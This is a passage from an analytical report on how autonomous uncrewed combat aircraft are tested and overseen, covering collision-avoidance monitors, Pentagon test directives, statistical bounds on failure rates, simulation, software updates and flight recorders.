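TCAS, the airliners' collision avoidance system, performs the first half of the cycle but leaves the flying to the pilots. As Katz and colleagues describe it, TCAS extends both aircraft's paths at constant velocity and raises an alert if the time to closest approach and the miss distance fall below set thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it recommends the gentlest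 manoeuvre in that direction that achieves the required separation, which is 400 feet in one example. A monitor that flies the aircraft itself saves most of those five seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers about 1 km.

Simple rules have proved hard to change. TCAS produces many needless alerts in today's denser traffic, but adjusting one rule or parameter can affect collision risk and alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. According to Katz and colleagues, even small changes need extensive analysis. Needless interventions would be a worse problem for an uncrewed aircraft in radio silence, since nobody could override the monitor.

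Radio silence also weakens the separation check. TCAS finds other aircraft by interrogating their transponders by radio, as often as once a second. An aircraft under strict emissions control can't transmit these interrogations, and friendly aircraft nearby may have switched their transponders off. Cameras and infrared sensors can partly compensate, and the newer ACAS X accepts their data, but cloud can block their view. The terrain, area and fuel checks need no transmissions.

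The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control at the last safe moment, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is good evidence that a monitor can work in a fast jet, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and didn't. There appears to be no comparable public count of saves for uncrewed wingmen. In Search's flight tests, a human did the monitor's job.

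### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon system to be tested realistically, whatever its procurement route. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive opponents who take realistic countermeasures. Because the department counts jamming among the causes of failure, a test programme for an armed wingman that omitted jamming would be hard to justify. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which may appear only when the parts of a system interact.

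The directive is most specific about changes made after the first operational tests. Testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where they can, and must identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require the whole system to repeat operational testing.

This emphasis on transitions is sensible because the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington in 2010 apparently failed while changing from one state to another. The generic lost-link script described earlier has seven states, so there are 42 possible moves between them. Most should never happen, but testers need to confirm that they can't. Adding an eighth state for planned radio silence creates 14 more possible moves.

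The directive does not specify how low a failure rate must be to give sufficient confidence, and leaves such thresholds to the department's research and engineering office. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI with new data. Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy changes tactics, but it gives testers less time with each version. The waiver for urgent cases covers the senior review but not the testing chapter. None of these requirements apply to unarmed aircraft.

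### Tests with jamming and silence

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports to Congress each year on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, has no chapter on Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The report covers the year to September 2025, before most of the aircraft's flights. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July by GAO, Congress's audit office, has no separate assessment of them either. This leaves the public without an independent account of any tests in realistic conditions, though the Air Force may have run some.

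DOT&E's findings on other systems are a reason for caution. It judged the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of the shortfalls included early fielding without operational tests, test articles that differed from the fielded version, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. Non-explosive threat testing covered cyberattack more often than electromagnetic attack, which includes jamming.

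Part of the problem is inadequate test equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for a larger and more varied set of emitters to imitate a modern opponent's radars, satellite navigation jammers and data-link jammers at a realistic density. It also calls for ranges to have uncrewed stand-in aircraft, safe airspace for operating several at once, and instruments to record the effects. The BQM-177 target drone, which the US Navy used in its autonomy test in December 2025, still needs better electronic warfare equipment to imitate threats correctly.

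Testing has lagged behind fielding or production plans for two uncrewed Navy aircraft. The Navy declared the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance aircraft, ready for initial operations in July 2023. It has since fielded five more configurations without starting the initial operational tests, according to DOT&E. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* reports that GAO found the Navy planned to begin low-rate production of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, before completing testing.

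Test pilots are no longer the only people operating the wingmen. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that members of the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew daily sorties with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base, assigning it tasks in flight and handling its data afterwards. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a later multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In April 2026, a Marine Corps Valkyrie demonstrated electronic warfare equipment and a control link that reaches beyond the horizon, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Demonstrating a long-range link or electronic warfare equipment does not measure an aircraft's choices after an opponent has cut the link.

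DARPA's CODE flights in 2018 and 2019 remain the clearest public tests without communications, but DARPA published no success rates. Complete silence is hard to test because ranges usually require an experimental aircraft to report its position and accept an order to end the flight. Testers can simulate silence by hiding the position reports from the crew while safety staff monitor them. This tests the crew and the autonomy software fairly well, but it does not show whether an opponent could have detected the aircraft.

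### How many flights are enough

A run of successful tests limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. If each flight has a probability p of failure and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

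Three hundred flights without a failure support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 flights without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. One failure in 300 flights raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and roughly 175 more flights without a failure would bring it back to 1 per cent.

The published tests are too few to demonstrate a low failure rate. Even if all four runs of CODE's final demonstration succeeded, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 53 per cent. The X-62A made 27 intercepts, and if none failed, which the published account doesn't establish, the bound would be 10.5 per cent. Those intercepts came from only eight flights, so they were probably not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

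Repetition can make a test programme look much stronger than it is. If 300 flights consist of ten routes flown 30 times each, and success depends only on the route, the testers have effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent. If only 20 of the 300 flights involved jamming, the bound for jammed flights is 14 per cent. A commander who plans to use the aircraft under jamming should ask for that figure instead of the overall one.

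Testing several versions of the aircraft and software requires more flights. The US Air Force has moved both the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A into full development and chosen three suppliers of autonomy software, according to Defense Daily's *General Atomics And Anduril Continue Into CCA EMD*. If all three suppliers' software flew on both aircraft, bounding the failure rate of each of the six combinations separately at 1 per cent would take a total of 1,800 flights without a failure. Tests of one combination provide some evidence about another, but how much depends on what they share.

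Civil aviation shows that testing alone can't demonstrate very high levels of safety. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would take almost two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of flying by the world's jet fleet. Engineers therefore have to combine test flights with simulation, analysis of the design and long experience in service.

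### Simulation, updates and unfamiliar opponents

Pang and colleagues simulated more than two million flights to study poor control links, far more than any air force could fly for a test. Engineers can also simulate rare conditions more often than they occur in practice. If one flight in 100 meets jamming, 30,000 ordinary simulations contain only about 300 jammed flights. Simulating 30,000 jammed flights instead gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for flights under jamming.

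The bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated conditions. A million simulated flights without a failure give a bound of three in a million. But if one real flight in 200 meets a condition that the simulation leaves out, such as ice on an antenna, and the software fails in half of those flights, the real failure rate is 1 in 400, more than 800 times the bound. More simulated flights won't reveal the difference.

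Real flights are therefore most valuable as a check on the simulation. Testers should predict the result of each flight and investigate when the actual result differs, even if the aircraft does well. DOT&E accepts that nobody can test every combat situation live, but wants testers to compare models with physical results rigorously and continually. In 2025 it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because they lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

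Models of enemy weapons are the weakest part of simulated testing. DOT&E says leading opponents develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop detailed, validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E recommends a simulated range that can test the real software and computers of autonomous systems. So far, though, GAO has found few programmes testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment.

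Combining real and simulated parts in a test is a useful compromise. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a test in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target while people oversaw the release. Such a test exercises the real aircraft and weapon without the need to build a realistic target, but the result depends on how well the digital target imitates a real one.

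Software updates also weaken the evidence. Strictly, the count of flights without a failure restarts with each new version. If engineers update the software every week and the fleet makes 50 flights a week, even a week without failures can't show that a version's failure rate is below about 6 per cent per flight. That is too pessimistic for a change to a screen's colours but about right for a retrained neural network. If a separate monitor and its back-up controller stay the same, most of the evidence that the aircraft will remain inside its area still holds after any change to the autonomy software.

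AI tools that write code make frequent updates easier. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new Pentagon rules require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rules, in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. They treat AI-generated code as unverified and make developers fully accountable for it. Such review can catch a bad change, but it reveals little about how the whole aircraft will behave, so it can't replace retesting.

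The 3/n bound applies only if conditions occur about as often in service as they did in the tests, and an opponent can change how often they occur. A flaw triggered by an unusual combination of signals might appear by chance once in 10,000 flights, so 300 tests would almost certainly miss it. But an opponent who discovers the combination can transmit it on every flight. Testers should therefore also have people search deliberately for failures, and record how long each one took to find.

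### Records and post-flight review

An aircraft has to store much more than its position for a crew or an investigator to work out why it made a choice, because a track on a map shows only where it went.

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Each input, with its source, time and age | Whether the software relied on old or false information |
| Software version, order, weights and limits | Which rules applied at the time |
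| Routes considered, their scores and any limits they broke | Why the chosen route won, and by how much |
| Monitor takeovers and the limit involved | Which program was flying the aircraft |
| Messages sent, received and rejected | What the aircraft and the crew could have known |
| The crew's display and responses | Whether the crew had a fair chance to notice an error |

Records of replanning decisions are small. If each decision takes 12 kilobytes and the software replans every two minutes, an eight-hour flight produces about 3 megabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes for video at 10 megabits a second. But sending even 3 megabytes over a 2,400-bit-per-second link would take more than two and a half hours, so the full record usually has to stay on board until the aircraft lands.

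A graph search uses scores to choose a route, so the stored scores explain the choice. A neural network produces no such scores, and an explanation written afterwards by another program may be plausible but wrong. Investigators can instead replay the flight with the same software, inputs and random numbers, then change one input at a time. In the earlier example, a broadcast raised the risk on route B from 2 to 2.5 per cent and the software switched to route A. If a replay with the old figure keeps the aircraft on B, the broadcast caused the switch.

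The Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The aircraft's records alone aren't enough for that, because if false signals moved its calculated position by 3 km, every entry in the log will contain the same error. DOT&E wants test ranges to collect position data from several sources so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. In combat, the best substitutes for range data are usually other aircraft's logs, distant radar tracks and the aircraft's own photographs.

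Someone also has to read the records. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty, but developers need to decide what to record before they finish the software.

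The flights most worth investigating are often those that leave no log. Suppose the software makes eight bad route choices in 100 flights, and ten aircraft are lost, six of them because of those choices. Reviewers with only the 90 surviving logs would find two bad choices and estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent, when the true rate is 8 per cent. They should count each unexplained loss as a possible software error until other evidence rules it out.

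A crash-proof recorder helps only if friendly forces can reach the wreckage. If the enemy gets there first, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Russian S-70, the log could reveal how the software chooses its routes, so the aircraft should encrypt it. An aircraft can also send a 100-byte summary of each major decision to a nearby aircraft, which takes a third of a second at 2,400 bits a second. It can't do this under complete radio silence, so without the recorder, investigators have to rerun the loaded order on the ground and guess what the sensors detected.
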